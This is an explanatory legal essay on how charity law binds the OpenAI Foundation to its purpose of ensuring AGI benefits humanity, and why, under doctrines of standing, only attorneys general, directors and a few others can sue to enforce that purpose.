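# Who can enforce an AI lab's charitable duty to benefit humanity

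## How a charity is bound to its purpose, and how OpenAI became one

A charity now named the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. The charity's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. American law requires the people who run a charity to follow its purpose, but it lets very few people sue to enforce that duty, and the general public is not among them.

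The gap between the duty and the means of enforcing it drew little notice while OpenAI was a small research lab. By June 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion and had filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Two episodes have tested the duty. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's plan to restructure itself and let an amended version go ahead in October 2025. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo OpenAI's shift to operating for profit, but a federal judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed too late.

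### Purpose in place of owners

A business corporation has owners. Its stockholders elect the directors, share in the profits and can sue when directors enrich themselves at the company's expense. Their own money is at risk, so they have a reason to watch the directors.

A charity has nobody in that position. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* quotes a passage from the one on charities, which says that a charity can neither have private owners nor adopt the pursuit of profit as its purpose. It must have a purpose that benefits the public and state that purpose in its organizational documents. A charity may still earn money and hold shares in a business, but it has no owners to whom it may pay the surplus.

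The public supports this arrangement through the tax system. Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code exempts qualifying charities from income tax, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, donors give up the money permanently. OpenAI sought deductible gifts from the beginning. Until it had its own 501(c)(3) status, Musk gave through YC.org, a fiscal sponsor, which is an organization that accepts deductible gifts for a project still waiting for its exemption. He later gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Donors can recommend grants from these accounts but cannot take the money back.

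Donors give up their claim to the money they give a charity, and the taxpayers who help fund it have no claim either. A charity therefore has no owners who would lose money if its directors neglected its purpose. Someone else must be able to enforce that purpose, and who can do so depends partly on the charity's legal form.

### Charitable corporations and charitable trusts

There are two main forms. One is the charitable trust, which is property that a trustee has a legal duty to use for a charitable purpose. The person who gives the property to create the trust is the settlor. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a ruling in Musk's case, Gonzalez Rogers (2026) says that a charitable trust in California requires a settlor who shows an intention to create a trust, property in the trust, and a charitable purpose.

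A charitable corporation is a nonprofit company with a charitable purpose. Directors run it, and nobody owns it. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, has no separate statute for such companies. Its general corporation law covers them along with other "nonstock" corporations, which cannot issue shares. A nonprofit nonstock corporation counts as charitable in Delaware if it is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3), according to *Chancery addresses charitable nonstock corporations* (2012).

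A charitable corporation can also hold money in a charitable trust. If a donor gives an incorporated hospital money specifically for medical research, that restricted gift can create a trust over the money. A gift for the hospital's general purposes does not create such a trust. The hospital must still spend that gift on its charitable purpose, but the duty comes from its founding document, not from the donor.

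A charity's legal form matters most when the people in charge have a personal interest in one of its deals. Delaware's Supreme Court decided such a case in 1991. The F.M. Kirby Foundation, a charitable corporation, owned 15 percent of a company called Alleghany. In 1985 it swapped its Alleghany shares for American Express stock that Alleghany held. The president of the foundation's board was also Alleghany's chairman, and all four of the foundation's directors owned large blocks of Alleghany stock.

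Delaware's attorney general asked the court to judge the swap by trust law, which nearly forbids self-interested deals. A trustee who makes one must prove both that it was fair and that the beneficiaries agreed to it after full disclosure. When beneficiaries cannot consent for themselves, a court can approve a deal that is in their best interest. Corporate law is more lenient, since it allows such a deal if directors with no stake in it approve it or if the interested directors prove that it was fair.

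In *Oberly v. Kirby*, Walsh (1991), writing for the court, applied corporate law rather than trust law. Walsh reasoned that a founder who sets up a trust accepts its strict rules, while one who sets up a corporation accepts more flexible ones, and that a court should respect the choice. The court let the swap stand. But because a charity exists for a limited purpose, its directors have a "special duty", which business directors do not have, to further its charitable goals and protect its assets. An action that poses a palpable and identifiable threat to those goals is outside the corporation's powers. Short of that, a court will not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's board any more than that of a commercial one, so a Delaware board can misjudge what serves its purpose and still act lawfully.

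California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, uses more of the language of trusts. Its Supreme Court held in *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953) that all the assets of a corporation organized solely for charitable purposes are held in charitable trust because of the purposes stated in its articles. OpenAI (2025), in a motion filed that October against Musk, cited the California and Delaware decisions together. Both tie a charity's assets to its written purpose. How strictly a court should review the directors of a Delaware corporation based in California is still open to argument.

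When OpenAI's 2025 restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also due to sit on the board of the business that the Foundation controls. Dealings between the Foundation and that business would be harder to defend under a trustee's standard than under a director's.

The corporate form also makes a purpose easier to change. Under an early American Law Institute draft that Katz quotes, a charity other than a trust may adopt a different charitable purpose by amending its articles. It may then use its assets for the old purpose or the new one, unless the terms of a restricted gift forbid it. OpenAI amended its own certificate of incorporation in April 2020, replacing a purpose about funding AI research with the present one about AGI and all of humanity. The draft covers only changes to another charitable purpose, so a board could not use it to turn the charity's assets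 over to private gain.

Whichever rules apply, somebody has to bring the case, and that person needs standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court. A judge will not hear even a strong claim from someone who lacks it. Charity law gives standing to a short list of people, and a person does not normally qualify just by being one of the many the charity exists to help.

The attorney general, a US state's chief law officer, heads the list and represents the public as the beneficiary of charities. Delaware's attorney general joined the Kirby lawsuit in that role and lost. The role is unusually broad for OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries whom the attorney general represents as "all of humanity".

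### OpenAI's legal form since 2015

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit corporation in December 2015. Its certificate of incorporation stated that it was not organized for anyone's private gain. According to its tax filings, it took in about $133 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, of which Musk gave roughly $38 million. By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not be enough. OpenAI later said it had expected to need around $10 billion to build AGI.

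In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap was "north of $250 billion", according to testimony that Gonzalez Rogers cites. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed into the subsidiary.

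That transfer was probably the most important step for the charity's purpose. Before it, the nonprofit ran the lab directly. Afterwards, a company with investors had the staff and the technology, while the nonprofit had control of the company and a claim on distant profits. OpenAI has always maintained that the nonprofit continued to govern the subsidiary, and legally it did. But the charity's purpose now governed the AI work through that control, so anything that weakened the control would also weaken the purpose's influence on the work.

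In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. One stated objective was to remove the nonprofit from formal control to reduce "private benefit risk", the danger that a charity ends up serving private interests. The idea became public in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported in September that Altman had told staff to expect a more traditional for-profit company the following year, and on 9 October Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review.

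OpenAI (2024) set out the plan on 27 December. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh against profit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it at a valuation set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would become very rich but lose its say over how OpenAI builds AI. OpenAI argued that it now needed to raise money on a scale at which investors wanted ordinary shares, and that the plan would multiply what donors had given the nonprofit. This argument is reasonable if the nonprofit's purpose is to fund good works, but much weaker if its purpose is to see that AGI itself goes well, because grants to hospitals and schools give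 a charity no influence over how anyone builds or releases AGI.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) dropped that part of the plan. The for-profit would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would keep control of it. OpenAI credited the reversal to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general, while the Delaware Department of Justice wrote of "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California colleague, Rob Bonta. On either account, the attorneys general obtained the central change without using their power to sue.

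OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it calls a recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the same day, in return for commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, with the same mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time, although it held only 26 percent of the equity at closing.

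That stake has nevertheless made the charity much larger. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a report by *The New York Times*, which obtained a tax filing showing that the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with holdings of about $167 billion. It is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Nearly all of that wealth is its stake in the company it is supposed to oversee, so holding back a profitable model for safety's sake could cost the Foundation money too.

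### Which AI developers answer to a charity

OpenAI is the only leading American AI developer controlled by a charity. That charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, which is a business with stockholders. Charity law governs the Foundation's directors, its assets and how it uses its power over the company.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, also professes a duty to humanity, but under a different body of law. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation that must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by financially disinterested trustees, can elect a majority of Anthropic's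 board.

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and SpaceX's AI division all belong to companies with stockholders, which no charity can have. Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, and Meta are not public benefit corporations (PBCs) either. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that the few PBCs on the stock market are all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI.

Any of these companies can promise to benefit humanity, and stockholders or regulators may have ways to hold it to that promise. OpenAI is the only one whose promise is also the purpose of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The law requires the Foundation to use its $167 billion in assets, and its power to choose who runs the business, for that purpose. The Foundation's board had eight members when it took on this role. Who can take the board to court if it strays from the purpose?

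## What a duty to benefit all of humanity requires

To decide whether the OpenAI Foundation's board has strayed from the Foundation's purpose, a judge has to know what that purpose is. OpenAI has stated it differently in its certificate of incorporation, its tax returns, its contracts with investors and a policy document called the Charter. Charity law binds the board to the certificate. The other texts matter mainly as evidence of what the directors thought they were doing.

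### The purpose clauses of 2015 and 2020

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes its original certificate of incorporation from December 2015. In its motion against Musk, OpenAI presented the 2015 statement of purpose alongside the amended one from April 2020.

| | Certificate of December 2015 | Amendment of April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific purpose | To fund research, development and distribution of AI technology | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
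| Resulting technology | Will benefit the public; OpenAI will seek to open source it "when applicable" | Will benefit the public; OpenAI will seek to distribute it "when applicable" |
| Private gain | OpenAI does not exist for anyone's private gain | The same |

Under the 2015 clause, the charity's job was to fund AI research and its spread, and a judge could check that by looking at where the money went. The 2020 clause instead makes the charity responsible for how AGI turns out for everyone. That duty is heavier on paper, but it also gives the board many more ways to spend money. In 2020, the charity gave $10 million to UBI Charitable, which supports basic-income programs, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. Such a grant is hard to describe as funding for AI technology, but it fits easily under a purpose of spreading AGI's benefits.

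The 2020 clause does not oblige OpenAI to build AGI itself. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition that opposed OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control, emphasizes this point. A board could in principle serve the purpose by slowing down or helping a rival.

The switch from "open source" to "distribute" loosened the duty. Open sourcing a model means publishing it so that anyone can run, study and modify it. A company can distribute a model while keeping it secret, by letting people use it over the internet. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, counts ChatGPT's more than 500 million users as progress on the mission. The old promise was already weak, since OpenAI only had to "seek" to open source its work, and only "when applicable", but it gave critics something definite to hold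 the board to.

### Tax returns and the Charter

Every year a charity must describe its mission to the Internal Revenue Service. Simon Willison's *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026) collects OpenAI's answers for 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI aimed to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and to help the world build safe AI. In 2018 it dropped a promise to share its plans openly. In 2022 it added the word "safely" to its aim of building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and it kept that wording for 2023. In the return for 2024, OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about artificial general intelligence benefiting all of humanity.

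In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, Alnoor Ebrahim pointed out the missing "safely" and linked it to OpenAI's turn toward profit. Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier return included the word. However, Willison's list shows it only for 2022 and 2023, though the earlier statements did mention safe AI.

The deletion had less legal effect than the coverage suggested, because the directors' duty was the same before and after. The new sentence matches the purpose that had been in the certificate since April 2020, and neither purpose clause contains the word "safely". OpenAI had let the two texts differ for years. Its return for 2020, which an officer signed in November 2021, still had the old wording about digital intelligence. A plaintiff can cite the older returns to show that OpenAI's leaders once understood the mission to include safety and freedom from financial pressure. According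 to Willison, the IRS can also use the statement to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission.

The Charter is a statement of strategy, which OpenAI describes as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. OpenAI says in the Charter that it will consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve safe and beneficial AGI. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A board can rewrite a policy without amending the certificate, so breaking the Charter is not in itself a breach of the charitable purpose.

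Contracts have given the Charter some force. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), members of an investment vehicle accepted that the mission and the Charter's principles came before any obligation to make a profit. The 2025 restructuring terms also require OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter as its principles, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026).

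### Why so broad a purpose is still charitable

A private trust with a purpose this broad would fail, because a court has to be able to identify its beneficiaries. A charitable trust has to benefit the community at large, so an open-ended group of beneficiaries is normal. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers took the test for a charitable purpose from the American Law Institute's Restatement on trusts. Charitable purposes include advancing knowledge and education, and anything else that benefits the community. The Restatement sets "no fixed standard" for that last category, because a community's interests change with time and place. A donor may even leave money "for charitable purposes" and let a trustee choose the causes.

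The purpose of making sure that a powerful technology benefits everyone easily meets this test. The IRS accepted OpenAI as a charity in November 2016, when the certificate still stated the narrower purpose.

### How the purpose can change

OpenAI's directors could change the purpose without a vote by anyone outside the board. Under the bylaws of January 2016, the corporation's members vote on amendments to the certificate, and the members are the directors.

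It is unclear whether an amended purpose clause applies to money the charity already has. OpenAI received about $130 million of its $133 million in early donations before 2020, while the 2015 clause was in force. The American Law Institute draft would let the board spend unrestricted gifts on either the old or the new purpose, but *Pacific Home* may support a stricter rule. If a charity's stated purpose puts its assets in trust, assets received under the 2015 clause are arguably still held in trust for the 2015 purpose, including its promise on open source.

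The original certificate gives that reading some support, since it made OpenAI's property "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in its third article. OpenAI could answer that the third article now contains the 2020 wording. No court seems to have settled this point as it applies to OpenAI.

A board that lacks the power to change a purpose can ask a court to do so under a doctrine called cy pres. The court must first find that the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful, or, in some states, wasteful. It then chooses a new purpose close to the old one. After the American Civil War, for example, Massachusetts's highest court redirected a bequest meant for campaigning against slavery to educating formerly enslaved people.

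Cy pres would be of little use to an AI lab that is short of capital, because a purpose that has become expensive is still possible. OpenAI, for example, could keep working toward beneficial AGI by helping other developers, as its Charter allows. A court also could not use cy pres to give the assets to investors, because the new purpose must be charitable too.

### What directors owe the purpose

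Lawyers usually divide the duties of a charity's directors into care, loyalty and obedience. Care means making decisions with adequate information and attention. Loyalty means putting the charity's interests ahead of one's own. Obedience means keeping to the charity's purpose. It has no close counterpart in an ordinary business, which can usually move into whatever line of work is most profitable.

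In Delaware, the "special duty" from *Oberly v. Kirby* is much the same as the duty of obedience. Not For Private Gain relied on this special duty to argue that OpenAI could not lawfully end the nonprofit's control of the business.

The duty of obedience applies to everything the Foundation's directors do for it, including how they vote its shares in OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group's own directors weigh the mission against profit, except on safety and security issues, where a rule obtained by the California Attorney General (2025) requires them to consider only the mission.

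Courts enforce these duties with restraint. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the corporation. A plaintiff has to overcome that presumption before the judge will examine the decision itself. In Delaware, carelessness overcomes it only if it amounts to gross negligence. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws also protect directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from outside experts whom the corporation chose with reasonable care.

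Charity boards get the same deference under *Oberly*, unless a director's personal stake in a deal removes it. Directors who then have to prove the deal was fair must show both a fair process and a fair price.

### Is the purpose too vague to enforce?

Put the breadth of the purpose together with this deference, and one can argue that the purpose binds nobody:

1. A court can enforce a duty only if it can tell when someone has broken it.
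2. To tell whether OpenAI's directors have broken theirs, a court would need a standard for what benefits all of humanity.
3. There is no such standard in the certificate or in the law.
4. Without a standard, a court will defer to the board's view.
5. So any decision that the directors sincerely defend as good for humanity is lawful, and the purpose rules nothing out.

It is hard to deny that the standard is missing. People who know the subject well disagree about how to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of catastrophe, or the interests of people alive today against those of later generations, and the certificate doesn't rank these things. Some who want OpenAI to be more accountable concede this. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* urged OpenAI to define safe AGI and benefit to all of humanity in OpenAI Group's charter.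 The purpose can also be read very broadly. In a 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers argued that employees' financial interests in the for-profit advance the mission because OpenAI needs those interests to attract talent.

A court can decide whether directors have misused a charity's assets without a standard for what benefits humanity. If a director steers the charity's money to a company he owns, the court has to find out who got the money and on what terms. If the charity sells an asset for less than it is worth, the court has to value the asset. Even a trustee who holds money simply "for charitable purposes," a vaguer purpose than OpenAI's, may not take it for himself.

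Whether a charity has abandoned its purpose is harder to judge, but courts have ruled on it. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a charity that ran a Los Angeles hospital had leased it to another operator and planned to spend the rent on free clinics for the poor. A California appeals court held that the charity's articles required it to keep running a hospital, even though the clinics were clearly charitable. The court did not have to decide whether hospitals do more good than clinics.

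One could have made a similar argument against OpenAI's December 2024 plan, under which the nonprofit would have made grants but lost control of the business. But OpenAI's purpose is less specific than a hospital's, and its lawyers could have replied that the grants would spread AGI's benefits.

So the vagueness argument fails as a general claim, but the duties it doesn't apply to mostly concern money and control. Those duties are little help to someone who complains that honest directors, with nothing to gain personally, are taking too much risk with other people's lives, and the vagueness argument is largely right about that complaint.

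### Four decisions a court might review

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain. Suppose that OpenAI releases a model early, against the advice of its safety staff, and the committee allows it.

A court could ask whether the committee's members read the advice, had time to consider it, and had reasons connected to the mission, but it would not ask whether the risk was worth taking. Minutes showing that the members discussed only a competitor's launch date would damage their defense, as would evidence that a member stood to profit from the release. The rule on relying on experts might protect members who preferred one group of engineers to another, but it would hardly protect members who overruled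 everyone qualified to advise them. Without evidence of this kind, the directors would probably win even if the release went badly, unless they had received a warning so specific and grave that going ahead posed the "palpable and identifiable threat" that Walsh described.

**A model kept closed.** Whether the duty allowed this depends on the date. Before the April 2020 amendment, a court could have asked whether the board had considered publishing the model and why it decided against it. Fear of misuse would have been a good reason, since the same clause required the technology to benefit the public. A promise to a business partner would have been a weaker reason. OpenAI made such a promise in July 2019, when it gave Microsoft an exclusive license to commercialize one of its models for a year and agreed not to open source that model in the meantime.

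Since the amendment, OpenAI has only had to seek to distribute its technology, and offering the public a closed model through ChatGPT fits that description. A plaintiff would now need another source for a duty to publish, such as the terms Musk says he attached to his gifts.

**Technology sold too cheaply.** A court can go much further when a charity transfers property. OpenAI's nonprofit created the for-profit in 2019 and then moved nearly all of the nonprofit's intellectual property to it. In a petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website, a coalition accused OpenAI of losing the ability to protect its charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied that in 2019 the nonprofit had received a capped equity stake worth the fair market value of what it transferred, plus a claim on profits above the investors' caps. They said the price was based on an independent valuation that the nonprofit's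 board had requested.

They also distinguished two California Supreme Court cases the coalition had cited, *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967) and *In re Los Angeles County Pioneer Society* (1953). Both concerned charities that had allegedly passed assets to their own members, and the charity in *Lynch* had allegedly received nothing in return. OpenAI's transfer does look different, but a charity can also lose by selling assets for too little. A judge could test for that by asking who chose the valuer, what forecasts the valuer used, and how much of the price consisted of distant profits that might never arrive.

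The difficulty would be valuing the research. In *Oberly*, both sides of the swap were listed shares, so the court could use market prices. Research that might lead to AGI had no market price in 2019, and two honest experts could have valued it very differently. For later dealings, OpenAI did state a standard in its 2020 tax return. It said it required any contract between the charity and the for-profit to be on arm's-length terms, meaning terms that unrelated parties would accept, or on terms better for the charity.

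**A contract with a director's company** is the easiest of the four for a court, because the 2016 bylaws deal with it directly. A director's shares in the company do not alone invalidate the contract if the board knew the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approved it in good faith, or if it was fair to the charity when the board approved it. A judge could check what was disclosed to the board and whether the directors who voted had ties of their own. If the approval was defective, the judge could compare the price with what other suppliers charge. A deal that enriched a director could also bring tax penalties.

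Not For Private Gain reports that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards after the restructuring, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. That is not in itself a breach. If those companies buy from OpenAI Group, the rules for business corporations, rather than the charity's bylaws, govern the contracts. Charity law would still apply to what Vélez and Vince do as directors of the Foundation, for instance if they voted to keep an OpenAI Group executive in office in return for better terms for their own companies.

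## Why members of the public cannot sue

The OpenAI Foundation exists to benefit all of humanity, but being one of its beneficiaries does not give a person the right to sue it. The Delaware Department of Justice names the state's attorney general as the representative of OpenAI's beneficiaries, "all of humanity". The public therefore depends on a state official to enforce the foundation's duty. This arrangement is much older than OpenAI and comes from a difference between private and charitable trusts.

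### A trust without identifiable beneficiaries

Suppose a woman leaves $500,000 to a bank in trust for her two grandchildren. If the bank lends the money to its own failing subsidiary, the grandchildren bear the loss. They can demand to see the trust's accounts, sue the bank and ask a judge to replace it as trustee. Courts rely on beneficiaries to police the trustees of private trusts.

If a woman leaves money in trust for her grandchildren, they can sue the trustee to enforce it. Suppose she leaves the money to relieve poverty in her county instead. Nobody can list the people who will benefit. Some are not poor yet, some will never hear of the fund, and a family that applies cannot show that the trustee had to choose it over another. The trust is still valid because it is charitable, but nobody in the county has the right to sue that the grandchildren had. The law gives the job of enforcing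 the trust to a public officer, normally the attorney general.

OpenAI is the extreme case of this, because it is supposed to benefit everyone, not just the residents of a county.

### Why the law prefers a single enforcer

Delaware has refused to let members of the public sue in place of the missing beneficiary, even when a charity's purpose is about as wide as OpenAI's. The industrialist Howard Hughes set up a medical research institute in 1953 to advance science and apply it to "the improvement of the lot of mankind". He was its only trustee and died in 1976 without naming a successor. The attorney general and the administrator of Hughes's estate in Delaware then sued together to settle who should be in charge of the institute. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the administrator from the case and held that the attorney general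 has "exclusive power" to bring such actions.

The judge explained the rule by quoting a treatise on trusts. The people a charity affects are a large and shifting group, and often none of them can prove that they in particular would gain from it. If each could sue, trustees would face "unreasonable and vexatious litigation", and defending those suits would use up money meant for the charity's work. That worry is weaker for the OpenAI Foundation, which can afford lawyers, but the rule also has to protect small charities, such as a food bank with two employees.

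Letting anyone sue could also produce conflicting court orders. One person might sue to make OpenAI publish its models because openness benefits humanity, while another might sue to keep them closed because publication is dangerous. The Foundation might also have to defend the same decision many times, since a defeat for one plaintiff would not normally bind the next. An attorney general can bring one case on everyone's behalf.

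When a benefit is spread across billions of people, each person's share is too small to justify a lawsuit. People who sued anyway would often have another motive, such as a grudge or a business rivalry, and a judge would have little reason to think they spoke for everyone else.

The main objection to leaving enforcement to attorneys general is that there are few of them, they have many other duties, and they may never hear of a breach. The California Supreme Court took this objection seriously in 1964, and its decision still shapes the law there.

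### *Holt* and the fight over an osteopathic college

Since 1914, a charitable corporation in Los Angeles had run a college of osteopathy, a branch of medicine that emphasizes muscles, bones and manual treatment. In 1961 a majority of its board voted to seek accreditation as a conventional medical school and to drop "osteopathic" from its name. Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23, arguing that the college held more than $1.5 million in assets for teaching osteopathy and had raised donations on that understanding.

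The attorney general had reviewed the plan and decided not to oppose it, and had not authorized the three trustees to sue in the public's name. The majority trustees and the attorney general argued that only the attorney general could bring the case. The trial court agreed and dismissed it.

The California Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). Justice Roger Traynor accepted that a charity's beneficiaries are usually too indefinite a group to enforce its purpose themselves, and that charities need protection from harassing lawsuits. But he reasoned that an attorney general may not learn of wrongdoing, may not know the charity well enough to see the effect of that wrongdoing, and may find it burdensome to sue except over serious harm to the public.

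Trustees do not raise the same fear of endless litigation. They are few, they already have a duty to manage the charity, and they are the people most likely to notice a breach. Letting them sue does not displace the attorney general, who must be a party to the case and still represents the public in it. The three trustees could therefore proceed with their suit, and a trial would determine whether the new curriculum had abandoned the college's purpose. Justice McComb dissented, arguing that the legislature had given the power to sue to the attorney general alone.

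Traynor's criticism of attorneys general would also support letting members of the public sue, but the reasons for letting trustees sue would not. Members of the public have no duty to the charity, usually know little about its affairs, and are very numerous.

Traynor also found that the attorney general had judged the plan by the wrong test, asking whether it would harm the public interest instead of whether it kept the college's assets to the purpose for which the college had received them. An attorney general could make the same mistake with OpenAI, for example by approving a deal because it is good for the state's economy. Members of the public could not ask a court to correct the mistake, though under *Holt* a dissenting director might be able to.

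### Who may sue

California's legislature later wrote its own list of people who can sue over a breach of charitable trust, in section 5142 of the Corporations Code (reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*). Section 94(2) of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Trusts has a more general list. Delaware's rule, as stated in *Wier*, is by far the narrowest of the three.

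| Possible plaintiff | California, section 5142 | Restatement, section 94(2) | Delaware, under *Wier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director or fellow trustee | Yes | Yes | Not at issue in the case |
| Officer of the charity | Yes | Not listed | Not at issue in the case |
| Donor | Only with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets | Yes, as a settlor | No, after giving up all interest in the gift |
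| Person with a special interest | Not listed as such | Yes | No |
| Ordinary member of the public | No | No | No |

A reversionary interest is a right to get property back if a condition fails. Section 5142 also allows suits by the charity itself, a member suing in its name, or a relator, a private person authorized by the attorney general to sue. Letting members sue adds nobody at OpenAI, because under its 2016 bylaws the members are the directors. Anyone who sues, other than the attorney general or a relator, must notify the attorney general, who may join the case.

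Section 5142 also limits what a plaintiff can win. A court may cancel a contract only if every party to it is before the court and canceling it would be fair. Even then, the court may not cancel it if one of those parties gave value in good faith without knowing of the trust's restrictions. An investor in OpenAI could rely on this protection, but one who had read the certificate of incorporation would find it hard to claim ignorance.

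Courts have not settled which column of the table applies to OpenAI. In Musk's case, OpenAI argued that section 5142 covers only charities that California has chartered, and that no court had applied it to one from another state. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in January 2026 because OpenAI built up its charitable assets in California, has its main office there and allegedly broke its duties there. That is only one trial judge's view, and an appeals court could side with OpenAI, which has a serious argument based on the wording of the code.

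Delaware's position is also open to some doubt. *Wier* is a trial court's decision about a founder's estate, and Traynor had cited an older Delaware case among those that support suits by trustees or people with a special interest. But none of the three columns would help someone whose only tie to OpenAI is being human.

### What counts as a special interest

A special interest is a stake in a charity that sets someone apart from the general public. It is the only entry in the table that an outsider with no office, gift or contract might be able to use. Courts have no agreed test for it, but they mostly look at how small and definite the plaintiff's group is, what the charity has allegedly done, what the plaintiff wants the court to order, and whether the attorney general has failed to act.

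Whether a beneficiary can sue usually depends most on the size of the group the trust benefits. The California Court of Appeal's *The Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous v. Narcotics Anonymous World Services, Inc.* (2022) quotes two examples from the Restatement. If a trust exists to pay the pastor of a particular church, the pastor can enforce it. If a trust helps needy residents of a small town with medical bills, a resident who qualifies for that help can ordinarily sue on behalf of the whole group.

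A group can be larger and more scattered than that. In 2007 two Chinese dissidents and the wife of one of them sued Yahoo, alleging that it had given the Chinese government information from the men's email accounts that led to their imprisonment. Yahoo settled. Other Chinese citizens who had been imprisoned for dissent online later sued, claiming that the settlement had created a charitable trust to help people in their position. They said those in charge had drained the trust's funds and then ended its aid program.

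A district judge dismissed the case, but the D.C. Circuit reversed in *He Depu v. Yahoo! Inc* (2020), holding that the dissidents' special interest was enough to let them sue. The dissidents had estimated their group at about 800 to 1,200 people, according to Midpage's *Depu v. Yahoo Inc*, a summary of an earlier ruling in the case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later found in *Depu et al v. Oath Holdings, Inc. et al* (2022) that the settlement had created a charitable trust.

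The kind of wrong alleged also helped the dissidents' case. Trustees routinely make investments and turn down applicants, and a court that heard complaints about each such decision would end up running the charity. But ending a charity's main program is rare and hard to undo. The remedy matters too. Restoring the program would help the whole group, while a plaintiff who wants money or control looks more like a private litigant.

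In the Narcotics Anonymous case, a group calling itself the Autonomous Region sued the company that holds the fellowship's literature in trust. The group asked the court to remove the trustee, make the trustee give up its profits, let the group distribute the literature, and award the group legal fees. The California Court of Appeal refused to hear the claim, mainly because the trust was revocable. The fellowship as a whole had created the trust and could end it at any time, so it could police the trustee itself.

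OpenAI could not use that ground, because its original certificate irrevocably dedicated its property to its purposes and no settlor can take it back. The court's other remarks would help OpenAI more. The court noted that Narcotics Anonymous has hundreds of thousands of members and that the Autonomous Region had not shown that it belonged to a group "few in number". It reasoned that the limit on who can sue would have little effect if every part of a worldwide membership could sue.

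Long and close ties to a charity may not be enough to give someone the right to sue it. Students, alumni donors and a donor's heir sued Yale University over its plans for its divinity school, and argued that a person with a special interest should be able to sue when the attorney general does not act. The Connecticut appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, in an opinion reprinted in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, described a case in which an Israeli college sued Hadassah, a New York charity. The college had received money through Hadassah for many years, and donors had often earmarked their gifts for the college. A district judge still dismissed the suit for lack of a special interest, and the college appealed.

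A plaintiff would find it especially hard to prove inaction by the attorney general in OpenAI's case, because two attorneys general spent about a year on the restructuring and obtained changes to it. The plaintiff could still argue that they settled for too little.

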